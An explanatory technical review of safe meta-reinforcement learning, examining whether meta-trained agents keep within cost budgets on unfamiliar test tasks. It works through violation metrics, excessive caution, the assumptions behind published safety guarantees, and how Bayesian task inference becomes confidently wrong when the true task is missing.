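# Constraint satisfaction of meta-trained agents on out-of-distribution test tasks

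## Safe adaptation and unfamiliar tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Meta-reinforcement learning applies this process to a family of related tasks to produce a procedure for adapting quickly to a new task in the family. Safe meta-reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, such as a maximum number of collisions for a robot or a maximum time at dangerous glucose levels for a program that doses insulin. The agent has to stay within the limit on the new task, including while it is still finding out what the task is.

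Much of the theory assumes that the new task resembles the training tasks. A deployed agent may meet a task that does not, and may then exceed its safety limit or stay within it by achieving almost nothing. Direct measurements of either outcome are recent and come from a handful of simulated benchmarks. One group at the University of Virginia produced several of these benchmarks, beginning with those in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

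### Rewards, costs and the budget

In an example based on a benchmark by Moeini and colleagues, a robot moves through a dark room laid out as a grid. One cell holds a goal and many others hold obstacles. The robot senses only its own position. It earns a reward for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps onto an obstacle. An episode is one attempt of limited length, after which the robot returns to its starting cell and the room stays the same. The owner allows at most ten collisions per episode. In the benchmark, a 9 × 9 room might contain 25 obstacles, and the limit ranges from one collision to ten.

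The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and, here, an episode length T. The constrained version adds a cost function and a budget δ, the total cost the agent may incur in one episode. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives its return, G = R₁ + … + R_T. Adding up the costs gives its episode cost, G_c = C₁ + … + C_T. The agent should

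maximise E[G] subject to E[G_c] ≤ δ,

where E stands for the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. For the robot, δ is 10. A policy that satisfies the constraint on a given task is feasible for that task. (Some of the literature on generalisation uses the same four letters for a *contextual* Markov decision process, which has no costs in it.)

The E in the constraint means that it limits only the expected cost. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) object in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that such a limit still lets the agent violate safety at particular states. Suppose the robot has no collisions in half of its episodes and twenty in the other half. Its expected cost is ten, so it exactly meets the constraint even though it breaks the owner's rule in every episode with twenty collisions.

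Researchers also disagree about whether to average costs across episodes. Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost of each test episode, including the first, to stay within the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) constrains only the average over all test episodes, so low-cost later episodes can make up for a high-cost first one. Li and colleagues drop the budget and require that, with high probability, every state the agent visits is safe. The same set of episodes can therefore meet one of these definitions of safety and fail another.

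### Meta-training and three ways of adapting

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) explains meta-training with the example of a robot chef. Every home has a different kitchen, and a robot that learned each one from scratch would be slow and, because its early behaviour is random, possibly dangerous. The manufacturer instead trains it in many kitchens beforehand, using two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the robot to one kitchen, and the outer loop adjusts the adaptation procedure until it works well across kitchens. This takes more training data, and because the procedure is fitted to the training kitchens, it may work less well in others.

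In the safe version, the two phases also differ in whether violations are permitted. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) permits them during training in a simulator but not during testing in the real world, where every policy the agent tries while adapting must be feasible. In some applications of ordinary meta-reinforcement learning, the first few episodes on a new task do not count towards the score, and Beck and colleagues point out that this encourages risk-taking. A per-episode budget applies from the start, so the robot is limited to ten collisions even in its first episode, when it has no information about the room.

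What the agent does with its experience of the new task varies between methods, and there are three main families.

**Gradient updates from a learned starting point.** The best-known method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). Meta-training searches for initial policy parameters φ₀ from which a small amount of further learning goes a long way. On a new task the agent collects some episodes with the initial policy, estimates which change to the parameters would have raised its return, and takes a step in that direction:

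φ₁ = φ₀ + α ∇J(φ₀),

where J is the estimated return and α the step size. A safe variant can subtract a penalty for cost from J. Since the update is ordinary reinforcement learning, it goes on working in some fashion even when the task is strange. Beck and colleagues say that such methods converge to a locally optimal policy even if the test tasks differ from the training tasks, though they call the underlying guarantees weak and note that a single update can make the policy worse. The drawback is the appetite for data. In their example, a robot of this kind may touch a hot stove several times before the gradient estimate is good enough to stop it. Each touch is a cost. So the family with the best prospects of eventually learning an unfamiliar task may also run up the largest bill on the way.

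**A policy conditioned on an inferred task.** Here the agent keeps a belief, a probability for each task it considers possible, and the policy takes that belief as an input alongside the current state. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observation o:

new b(z) = P(o | z) b(z) / Σ P(o | z′) b(z′),

where z is a candidate task and the sum runs over all candidates z′. Say the robot gives equal probability to two rooms, and only room A has an obstacle in the next cell. Its bump sensor fires nine times in ten on an obstacle and one time in ten on bare floor. The robot steps forward, the sensor fires, and the probability of room A goes from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Exact calculation is out of reach for realistic problems, so methods such as PEARL and VariBAD train a neural network to compress recent experience into a short vector that stands in for the belief. This can be very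 quick when a few steps suffice to tell the tasks apart. It fails, according to Beck and colleagues, when the representations learned in training cannot express the new task. The formula gives one reason: a task that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever the robot runs into.

Some meta-trained agents are sequence models that adapt by reading their own history. The parameters stay fixed, and the network receives a record of the task so far: states, actions, rewards and, in the safe version, costs. An early method, RL², used a recurrent network, while recent ones mostly use transformers, the architecture behind language models. This approach is now usually called in-context reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds the condition that the history must contain evidence that changes later decisions, so a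 model that merely takes a prompt as input does not qualify. Such a network can react within a single step, so after an action incurs a cost once, the agent may never repeat it.

The second and third families are not sharply separated, since both often use the same kind of network and differ mainly in what its designers train it to predict. Researchers disagree more about how far the third generalises. Beck and colleagues report that these "black box" methods often struggle outside the training distribution. For example, a chef that never saw a stove in training is unlikely to work out how to use one. Moeini and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that most earlier meta-reinforcement learning amounts to matching the new task to a similar old one, but they credit in-context methods with strong generalisation to tasks far from the training distribution. Their evidence for this covers only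 rewards, because, by their account, none of the earlier in-context work had examined safety.

### New tasks and unfamiliar tasks

A new task can still be familiar if it comes from the same range as the training tasks, such as a speed limit between two that the agent has practised. Such a task is unseen but in-distribution. A task is out-of-distribution if the training distribution gives it little or no probability.

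Moeini and colleagues use a chessboard to show why the distinction matters. Earlier dark-room experiments placed goals at random across the whole map, with no test goal coinciding with a training goal. Similarly, if training goals are only on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals only on the white ones, every test goal is new. But each white square has black squares on all sides, so an agent that has learned to reach those can reach the white one by blending routes it already knows. This is interpolation, and success at it is little evidence that the agent can reach a goal in a part of the room that had no training goals. In their own benchmark, Moeini and colleagues therefore place goals and obstacles mostly near the centre for training and mostly near the edge for testing.

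Under the definition by probability, a task can be out of distribution and still be easy. The white squares of the chessboard had a probability of exactly zero in training, yet they are easy. Difficulty depends on where the new task lies relative to the training tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts test tasks by this relationship. If a task's settings fall inside the region that training covered, the test is interpolation. If each setting is familiar but the combination is not, it is combinatorial interpolation. For example, a robot that has practised on slippery floors with few obstacles and on dry floors with many might be tested on a slippery floor with many. If a setting goes beyond anything in training, the test is extrapolation, and it gets harder as more settings go beyond the training range.

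Interpolation is also more likely to work for rewards than for costs. Routes to neighbouring goals tend to be similar, so a blend of two good routes probably ends near the right place. But a cell can have a cost of 1 when the cell beside it has a cost of 0, so the blended route may cross an obstacle that neither practised route came near.

It helps to say what has changed as well as how far. Ni and Kamgarpour measure the distance between two tasks by comparing them part by part and taking the largest difference: in rewards, in constraint values, in starting states, and in the probabilities of moving from state to state. For the tests that researchers actually run, three kinds of change cover most of the ground:

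- A change of layout moves the goal or the hazards. The robot's actions still have their usual effects, but its record of where the danger lies is out of date.
- A change of dynamics alters what actions do. The floor is slippery and the robot slides one cell further than it used to; a patient responds differently to the same dose.
- A change of constraint alters what counts as a cost. In the locomotion tasks of Moeini and colleagues a simulated animal runs under a speed limit that it cannot observe, so a pace that cost nothing on one task is a violation on the next, with the same body on the same ground.

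The budget can also change, but this is less of a problem because the user sets it and can pass it to the agent as an input.

Researchers have not given these kinds of change equal attention. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing generalisation and found that 42 varied the states, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Their scheme has no category for a changed constraint. Run and Ding include the constraint among the things that can shift, and they note that the change may come during deployment, so that part of the agent's history describes a situation that no longer holds.

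The distance distinguishes poorly between small and large changes in layout. Moving one obstacle changes the cost of one cell from 1 to 0 and of another from 0 to 1, so the largest difference in cost is 1, the same as for rearranging the entire room.

### Violations

The most obvious failure is to exceed the budget. Two numbers describe it, and Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define both. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. The excess cost is the average of max(0, G_c − δ), that is, the average amount by which episodes go over, with every episode inside the budget counted as zero. Only violating episodes contribute to the excess cost, so

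excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot of the violating episodes.

Some invented figures show how this works. Robot A, with its budget of ten, runs ten episodes and has 6, 4, 9, 10, 3, 8, 16, 5, 7 and 12 collisions. Two episodes break the budget, one by 6 and one by 2. The violation rate is 0.2, the average overshoot is 4, and the excess cost is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The mean cost is 8, comfortably below the limit. Robot B goes over in four episodes, by 2 each time. Robot C goes over once, by 8. If B and C also have 80 collisions in total, the comparison looks like this:

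| Robot | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

These robots have the same mean cost and the same excess cost, so which one is safest depends on the kind of harm. If each collision beyond the tenth does the same amount of damage, they are equally safe. If the owner loses the insurance at the eleventh collision, however many follow, C is the safest. If damage builds up so that eighteen collisions wreck the machine, C is the least safe.

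Studies of safe in-context learning before the distillation paper reported the mean episode cost. Kwon and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the budget differs between test runs and a low mean can hide frequent or large violations. In one of their benchmarks, the method with the lower mean cost exceeded its budget more often. The violation rate is also imperfect, because it depends on the budgets the testers choose. In the shielding experiments of Kwon and colleagues, most violations occurred at budgets close to zero, where even a small cost exceeds the limit.

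### Excessive caution

The other failure is giving up reward that the agent could have earned within the budget. For example, a robot that never leaves its starting cell has no collisions, a violation rate of zero and an excess cost of zero, but it never finds the goal.

Caution is harder to measure than constraint violation because it requires comparing what the agent did with something it did not do. One candidate measure is the regret that Ni and Kamgarpour use, which is the expected return of the best feasible policy on a task minus that of the policy the agent deploys, summed over all deployed policies. This counts all the reward the agent failed to collect, whatever the reason. An agent may earn a low return with few constraint violations for at least three reasons. It may be holding back, it may be incompetent and wandering in an area where there is nothing to hit, or the task may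 be impossible to do safely.

In practice, agents that fail at a task can still look safe. Kwon and colleagues tested the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from logged data and takes a target return and a target cost as inputs. In their dark room task, it did not learn to find the goal, but it exceeded its cost budget less often than either of the two methods it was compared with. In their locomotion tasks, a version of MAML with a cost penalty kept its cost below 1 but had a negative return, though they ran it under a different protocol and report it only as context. A ranking based only on constraint violations would rate both agents highly even though neither could do its task.

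In the dark room, a feasible policy always exists, even when the goal cannot be reached safely, because a robot that stands still has no collisions. If every route to the goal crosses eleven obstacles, no robot can reach it within ten collisions, and the right choice is to stay put. In other settings, doing nothing can also be unsafe. An untreated patient's glucose can leave the safe range, for example, and there may then be no feasible policy.

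Two checks help separate the explanations. One is to vary the budget, as Moeini and colleagues do. If an agent's return rises with its budget, the agent can earn more and was limiting itself, though perhaps rightly, since a tight budget puts some rewards out of reach. A flat return suggests that the agent lacks the skill or ignores the budget. The other check is to use a planning program to compute the best return possible on the map within ten collisions. If that is also low, the task itself limits the return.

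The planner sets an unfairly high standard, though, because it never has to hit obstacles to find them. Li and colleagues stress that the same physical position can allow different degrees of safety depending on the agent's belief about the task, and the same is true of reward. A fair standard for judging caution would be the best policy that starts with the robot's own uncertainty about the room, but nobody can compute that policy exactly except in small problems. The Virginia experiments mostly compare trained agents with one another, which can show that one agent missed reward that another collected at the same cost, but not how much reward they both missed.

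## What the safety guarantees assume about the test task

Several researchers have proved that a meta-trained agent will respect its safety constraint on a new task, but every such proof assumes something about the task. If an unfamiliar task violates that assumption, the agent may still behave safely, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees on each task

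The earliest of these proofs concern an average. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive one after another. On each task the agent starts from a learned initial policy, runs a standard safe-learning algorithm for M steps and ends with a final policy. They bound the average, over all N tasks so far, of the final policy's expected cost minus that task's limit. In the simplest version the bound is of the order of

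(1/√M) × √(log N / N + D²),

where D² measures how far the best policies for the individual tasks lie from a single shared starting point. The tasks need not come from any fixed distribution, which sounds generous, but strange tasks raise D and loosen the bound. The average also lets one task pay for another. If 99 tasks end with costs 1 below the limit and the hundredth ends 50 above it, the average violation is −0.49, which counts as satisfying the constraint. So the theorem implies nothing about any particular new task. It also leaves out the costs the agent incurs during the M steps. The initial policy must even give every action some probability in every state, so the robot in the dark room has to be willing to step onto an obstacle.

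Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, build on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that keeps each update small enough for local estimates of return and cost to stay accurate. Their algorithm, Meta-CPO, uses CPO in both the inner and the outer loop. They argue that with small enough steps, each outer update leaves average performance on the sampled training tasks at least as good as before, and that the same reasoning applies to cost. The argument does not ensure that the starting policy satisfies the constraints on a new task. If it does not, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost, to recover from a violation that has already happened. The software also could not handle the measure of step size that the proof needs, and Cho and Sun acknowledge that their substitute can compromise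 the guaranteed improvement. Their test tasks lie mostly outside the training ranges, where the argument does not apply.

A stronger result covers every policy the agent tries while adapting. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) requires the initial policy to satisfy the constraint on all tasks in a set Γ. If it does, and the step-size parameter is suitable, each adaptation step yields another policy that satisfies the constraint and earns at least as much reward. The designer can demand strict satisfaction, at some loss of reward, or allow a bounded violation and come closer to the best possible return. In both cases, the theorem covers every task in Γ, however rare, but no task outside it. The update formula also requires the effect of each action on reward and cost in the new task, which an agent would ordinarily have to learn by acting there. Ni and Kamgarpour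 therefore describe this guarantee as assuming a known test task.

The most recent theory, by Li and colleagues, defines safety in terms of the agent's belief. Their safety value is the probability, under the current belief about the task, that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes a given action and then follows a given policy. To make the value easier to learn, they add a fixed chance that the episode ends after each step and compute the probability of staying safe until then. The test task has to come from the same prior distribution as the training tasks. A safety value of 0.99 could mean that the agent is certain to stay safe on 99 of 100 equally likely tasks and certain to enter an unsafe state on the other. A task with prior probability zero does not affect the value, however dangerous it is.

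### A cover of training tasks and one policy for all of them

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the test task, and they describe their procedure in enough detail to trace what it does on an unfamiliar one. Each step yields a safety score between −1 and 1, where higher is safer, unlike a cost. A score t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The policy's constraint value is the expected sum of these discounted scores. It must be at least 0, and the amount by which it exceeds 0 is the policy's safety margin, ξ. With γ = 0.9, the constraint value lies between −10 and 10.

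Training takes place in a simulator and has four steps:

1. The algorithm samples a large number of tasks from the training distribution.
2. It picks out a smaller set, the cover, such that nearly every sampled task lies within a distance ε of some member. Distance is again the largest difference in any one component. The selection is greedy: the algorithm repeatedly adds the task that has the most uncovered neighbours.
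3. For each task in the cover it computes a near-optimal policy. These are the candidates.
4. It computes one further policy, π_s, that is feasible with margin ξ on every task in the cover. One way to find it is to keep correcting the policy on whichever task it currently violates most.

The algorithm also records what reward and constraint value each candidate, and π_s, should produce on the corresponding task in the cover.

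Step 4 works only if such a policy exists. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that some policy has margin ξ on every task in the family, and Xu and Zhu's method relies on a similar assumption. The policy must achieve this without identifying the task, because the theory considers only policies that choose actions from the current state. Standing still is enough in the dark room, as is running slower than the lowest limit for an animal with a hidden speed limit. Insulin dosing is harder, because a rule cautious enough for the most sensitive patient may leave the least sensitive one with high glucose for hours, and then no single rule has a margin on both. The assumption can therefore fail even for patients within the training range.

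The cover is also incomplete by design. Its quality depends on a small number η that the designer chooses, and the proof allows up to 6η of the training distribution to lie outside the cover. With η = 0.01, up to 6% of tasks drawn from that distribution may have no close neighbour in the cover. These tend to be rare tasks, because the greedy selection covers crowded regions first. An unusual patient from the training population can therefore be as unprotected as a patient from a different population.

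For this algorithm, a test task's distance from the cover matters more than whether it belongs to the training distribution. Even a task with probability zero in training has the cover's full protection if it lies within ε of a task in the cover.

### From the safe policy to a better one

On the test task the agent does not know which candidate is right. It selects the one with the highest recorded reward and mixes it with π_s:

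mixture = (1 − α) π_s + α π_candidate.

At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the candidate with probability α and π_s otherwise, and follows that choice for the whole episode. The probability α starts at 0, so at first the agent follows only π_s.

After each episode comes an elimination test. The agent compares its average reward and average constraint value with the recorded predictions for the current mixture. It discards the candidate if either average is off by more than

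√(2 ln(4K/η) / (n(1 − γ)²)) + ε(L + 1),

where n is the number of episodes with this mixture, K is the total number of test episodes and L is a constant explained below. The first term allows for chance and shrinks as episodes accumulate. The second allows for the small difference between the test task and its nearest neighbour in the cover. When the agent discards a candidate, it selects the next best one and sets α back to 0.

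If the candidate survives for long enough, α goes up. The first increase is small enough to be safe even if the candidate is as bad as possible. Take γ = 0.9 and a recorded margin of 1 for π_s, and ignore the terms in ε. By this stage the data show that the true margin of π_s is at least 0.5. The worst possible candidate has a constraint value of −10. With α = 1/21 the mixture then has a constraint value of at least

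(20/21) × 0.5 − (1/21) × 10 = 0,

which is just feasible in expectation, although one episode in 21 may consist of nothing but unsafe steps. Further episodes give a better estimate of how the candidate behaves, and α rises in steps until the agent follows the candidate almost all the time.

The theorem states that, for a test task drawn from the training distribution, all the policies the agent deploys are feasible with probability at least

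1 − 26η − 9η ln C,

where C is the number of neighbourhoods of radius ε needed to cover all but a fraction η of the distribution. The theorem also limits the reward that the agent loses along the way. The constants are large. If C is 100 and the designer wants 95% confidence, η has to be about 0.00074. The training algorithm then begins by sampling roughly 95 million tasks, and doubles the number until its estimate of the coverage is accurate enough. Ni and Kamgarpour regard this as acceptable because simulation is cheap.

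### How far the safety margin stretches

Suppose that π_s has margin ξ on some task in the cover. The proof limits how much its constraint value can change on another task at distance d:

change in constraint value ≤ L × d, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)².

The first part of L comes from differences in the score for each step, which add up over the episode. The second comes from differences in where actions lead, and it is much larger because one changed transition can put the robot in a different place, which may change everything after it.

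The policy is sure to remain feasible as long as L × d is no greater than ξ, that is, up to a distance of ξ/L. With γ = 0.9,

L = 10 + 1.8/0.01 = 190,

so a margin of 1 is enough for a distance of 1/190, or about 0.005. This corresponds to a floor on which the probability of slipping into the next cell has changed by half a percentage point. With γ = 0.99, where the agent looks about ten times further ahead, L is 19,900 and the tolerated distance falls to 0.00005. The full theorem is stricter still, because it has to absorb several errors at once. It requires (8L + 18)ε ≤ ξ, which for γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1 makes the radius of each neighbourhood at most 0.00065.

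This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the worst case, in which every difference between the tasks does as much harm as possible. Beyond a distance of about 0.1, the bound allows for changes greater than 20, the full range of the constraint value. Most policies will be less fragile than this. For example, a robot that stands still is safe in any room where its own cell is clear, even though any two different rooms are at least 1 apart. A policy may be safe at 200 times the tolerated distance, but the bound cannot guarantee it.

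By the same arithmetic, changes of layout are a problem even inside the training distribution. No room lies within 0.00065 of another, so the cover must include each one separately. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange 25 obstacles in a 9 × 9 room. Unless training concentrates on a very small number of rooms, no computer could build the whole cover, and almost every new room would fall outside any part that was built. The theory suits tasks that differ by small continuous amounts, such as in friction, much better than tasks that differ in layout.

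### The algorithm on a task outside the cover

Suppose the obstacles are near the centre in every training room, so π_s keeps to the edge, but the test room has them along the edge. Ni and Kamgarpour do not examine such a case, but their algorithm is explicit enough to trace what would happen.

In the first episode α is 0, so the agent runs π_s and hits obstacles. No earlier step can prevent this, because the elimination test needs data from the test task, and the agent can only get that data by running π_s.

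The test is also slow. Suppose the recorded constraint value of π_s is 1 and its true value in this room is −1. With γ = 0.9, K = 100,000 and the values of η and ε above, the threshold after n episodes is about 63/√n + 0.12. After one episode it is about 63, more than three times the largest possible discrepancy. It falls below the actual discrepancy of 2 only after more than 1,100 episodes. An engineer could use a tighter test, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

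At that point the agent discards the candidate, which has never run, and keeps the unsafe policy π_s. It then selects the next candidate, sets α to 0 and runs π_s again, probably for another 1,100 episodes. With 20 candidates, all with similar records, the agent follows an infeasible policy for about 23,000 episodes in total. Since π_s has a margin of at least ξ in every record, an infeasible π_s contradicts all of them, and with enough episodes the agent will run out of candidates.

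The algorithm has no rule for an empty candidate list. Its next step is to select the remaining candidate with the highest recorded reward, which is impossible when none remain. The theorem doesn't need such a rule, because on a task inside the cover the right candidate survives with high probability, so the list should never be empty. On an unfamiliar task, someone has to decide what the agent does. It could keep running π_s, which is unsafe here, or it could stop, which is fine in a dark room but would leave a patient who needs insulin untreated. An empty list is at least a sign that the task is outside the cover, but this sign comes very late.

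If π_s is safe on the unfamiliar task, the argument that the later mixtures are safe still holds, with the same high probability. The theorem is restricted to tasks from the training distribution, but on the safety side the proof uses that restriction only to show that π_s is feasible at the start. Every later increase in α relies on data from the test task itself, and the calculation with the worst possible candidate makes no assumption about where the task came from. The agent does lose the assurance of good reward. None of the candidates may suit the new task, and the elimination test may remove a good one because its record is wrong. The agent could then be left with π_s, which would be safe but achieve little.

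The safety of the whole procedure on an unfamiliar task therefore depends on whether π_s is feasible there. Training on a wider range of tasks could help, but the number of tasks needed grows quickly as more settings vary. If one setting, such as the slipperiness of the floor, can put two tasks up to 1 apart, covering that range with neighbourhoods of radius 0.00065 takes about 770 tasks. Covering three independent settings of this kind takes about 450 million. Ni and Kamgarpour note that training brings little benefit when the tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions.

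Wider training also makes π_s harder to find. Each additional task can only rule out policies that were feasible on all the others, so the largest available margin shrinks or stays the same, and eventually there may be no feasible policy left. A smaller margin also slows adaptation. The number of test episodes that the theorem requires grows at least as fast as 1/ξ², so halving the margin at least quadruples it. A proven lower bound matches this growth, so no algorithm can avoid it on the hardest sets of tasks.

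### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a 7 × 7 grid. The robot earns a reward of 10 at every step once it has reached the goal, and incurs a cost of 10 for entering one of the unsafe cells in the third and fifth columns. Its expected discounted cost must not exceed 1.5. Tasks differ only in the noise level i, the probability that the robot moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose. When there is little noise, the best route is a short one up the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, but when there is more, a longer route along the boundary is better.

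The noise levels came from a bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour obtained π_s by computing the best policy for the highest noise level, 0.5, reasoning that a policy feasible there is feasible at all lower levels. They then drew ten test tasks independently from the same distribution and compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and two safe-learning algorithms without meta-training. All four algorithms started from π_s.

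All four satisfied the constraint throughout. The new algorithm lost roughly half as much reward as the best of the others. This is evidence that it learns faster, but not that it is safer, since the others were equally safe from the same starting point. The experiment also covered only ten tasks. Even if these were independent trials with no violations, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations on up to about a quarter of tasks.

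The grid gives a sense of how pessimistic the distance bound is. In the theorem's units, where the cost of a single step is at most 1, the limit of 1.5 becomes 0.15, and no policy can have a larger margin. Even with that margin, the tolerated distance is only 0.15/190, which corresponds to a change in noise of about 0.001, but π_s is feasible over the entire noise range from 0 to 0.5.

None of the ten test tasks was out of distribution, and Ni and Kamgarpour list distribution shift as future work. They could easily have added a grid with a noise level of 0.6. Since π_s is the best policy for 0.5, it may already be close to the constraint limit there, in which case it could exceed the limit at 0.6 from the first episode.

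## How task inference becomes confident and wrong

Ni and Kamgarpour's safe policy π_s is the same for every task. Most agents that adapt quickly instead infer the task from recent experience and choose actions to suit it. If the true task is not among those the agent considers possible, more experience can make it more confident in a wrong one. It then relies on cost predictions for the wrong task.

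### Bayes' rule when the true task is missing

A robot might know two kinds of floor, one where it slips with probability 0.05 at each step and one where it slips with probability 0.2. It starts out treating the two as equally likely. It is actually on a newly polished floor, where it slips with probability 0.5. The robot walks ten steps over open ground, where slipping does no harm, and slips five times.

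Bayes' rule updates this belief by weighting each floor by the probability of the data on that floor, then dividing by the sum over all known floors. A particular sequence of five slips and five firm steps has probability 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.000105 on the 0.2 floor and 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.00000024 on the 0.05 floor. The sequence is about 434 times more probable on the 0.2 floor, so the robot gives that floor a probability of 434/435, or 99.8%.

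The robot next reaches a ten-step walkway, where each slip adds 1 to the cost and the budget for the episode is 3. It predicts a cost of 2 and starts across, but the average cost of crossing is 5. The robot's estimate implies that about 12% of crossings would exceed the budget, but about 83% do.

The data fit the robot's conclusion badly. A floor with a slip probability of 0.2 produces exactly five slips in ten steps only 2.6% of the time. But the other known floor does so only 0.006% of the time, and Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. Dividing by the sum makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1 even when every candidate fits poorly. Only a separate check of absolute fit, like those discussed under "Detecting that a task is unfamiliar", could reveal the problem.

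The robot is also more confident here than it would be on a familiar floor. Ten steps on the real 0.2 floor typically produce two slips, which raise the probability of that floor to only 80%. Five slips are stronger evidence against the 0.05 floor, so they raise that probability further. A rule such as "act only when at least 95% sure of the task" would stop the robot on the familiar floor and let it proceed on the unfamiliar one.

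### The limit with more data

More data make things worse. With equal starting probabilities, the odds between two candidate tasks A and B are a product with one factor, P(o | A) / P(o | B), for each observation o. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum, and over many independent observations its average per step approaches

D(true ‖ B) − D(true ‖ A), where D(true ‖ z) = Σ P_true(o) log [P_true(o) / P(o | z)].

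D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly candidate z predicts what the true task produces. For the polished floor, it is 0.22 for the 0.2 candidate and 0.83 for the 0.05 candidate. The difference is 0.61, so each step multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.2 candidate by about e^0.61, or 1.84, on average. After twenty steps with ten slips, the odds are roughly 188,000 to 1.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result for a finite list of candidates. If one candidate has the smallest divergence from the truth, all divergences are finite, and every candidate starts with nonzero probability, then the probability of that closest candidate tends to 1, whether or not the true one is on the list. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for larger sets of candidates, including continuous ranges,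 and derive how fast belief concentrates.

Both results assume that the observations are independent and come from a single distribution. The slips satisfy this, but a robot's observations as it explores a room do not, because where it goes next depends on what it has already seen. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by examples that a finite divergence is not enough in general. They also give a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but differently distributed, which still excludes observations the agent influences. The theorem is therefore only a guide to what a meta-trained agent's belief may do, although every Bayesian update includes the rescaling that hides a poor fit.

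The nearest task is the nearest in terms of what the agent observes, which may have little to do with cost. The robot can underestimate the danger even when the unfamiliar task lies well inside the training range. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.1, between the two known values of 0.05 and 0.2. The divergence is slightly smaller for 0.05, so the belief drifts towards that value. After 300 steps with 30 slips, the robot is 99% sure that the slip probability is 0.05 and expects a cost of 0.5 on the walkway, half the true average.

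### The same error in the cautious direction

In the reverse case, the known floors have slip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the true floor's is 0.02. The robot walks ten steps without slipping, as it will about 82% of the time on such a floor. The odds in favour of 0.2 over 0.5 are then (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, about 110 to 1, so the robot assigns 0.2 a probability of 99%.

The walkway is again ten steps long, but the budget is now 1. The robot predicts a cost of about 2 and does not cross. The true expected cost is 0.2, and fewer than 2% of crossings would exceed the budget. The robot's violation rate is therefore zero, but it misses whatever reward lies on the other side.

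Taking more steps does not correct the error, because a predicted cost is an average of the candidates' costs, weighted by the belief, and so always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. This robot's prediction for the walkway can never fall below 2, however many steps it takes without slipping, and the first robot's could never rise above 2, however often it slipped. In this simple setting, an unfamiliar task leads to violations if its true cost is above the range of the known tasks, and to excessive caution if it is below.

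### A small probability for the true task

One remedy is to give unfamiliar tasks a little probability from the start, which statisticians call a grain of truth. With enough data, even a tiny initial probability on the true task can grow to nearly 1. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) object in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that a meta-trained agent often has only a short time on each task.

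The polished floor shows the problem. Let the first robot give a slip probability of 0.5 an initial probability of one in a thousand, and split the rest equally between 0.05 and 0.2. Suppose that it slips on half its steps:

| Steps taken | Probability of the true floor | Predicted cost of the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 15% | 2.4 |
| 30 | 62% | 3.9 |
| 40 | 94% | 4.8 |

The prediction passes the budget of 3 after about 25 steps. A robot that reaches the walkway after ten or twenty still crosses it.

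Simchowitz and colleagues put a limit on how much reward a wrong starting belief can cost. They study Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one task at random from its belief at each step and takes the action that would be best for it. Their main setting is a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Let H be the number of steps, B the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and ε the total variation distance between the true distribution of tasks and the one the agent assumes. (This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.) Then the expected reward differs from that of the same method with the correct starting belief by at most

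2 × H² × ε × B.

The bound grows with the square of H because each of the H decisions has a chance of up to about 2ε of differing due to the wrong belief, and once one differs, the agent may lose up to B at every step. A matching lower bound shows that the loss does grow as H²ε for some pairs of starting beliefs.

With H = 10, B = 1 and one unfamiliar task in every thousand, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. If all the tasks are unfamiliar, ε is 1 and the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 10.

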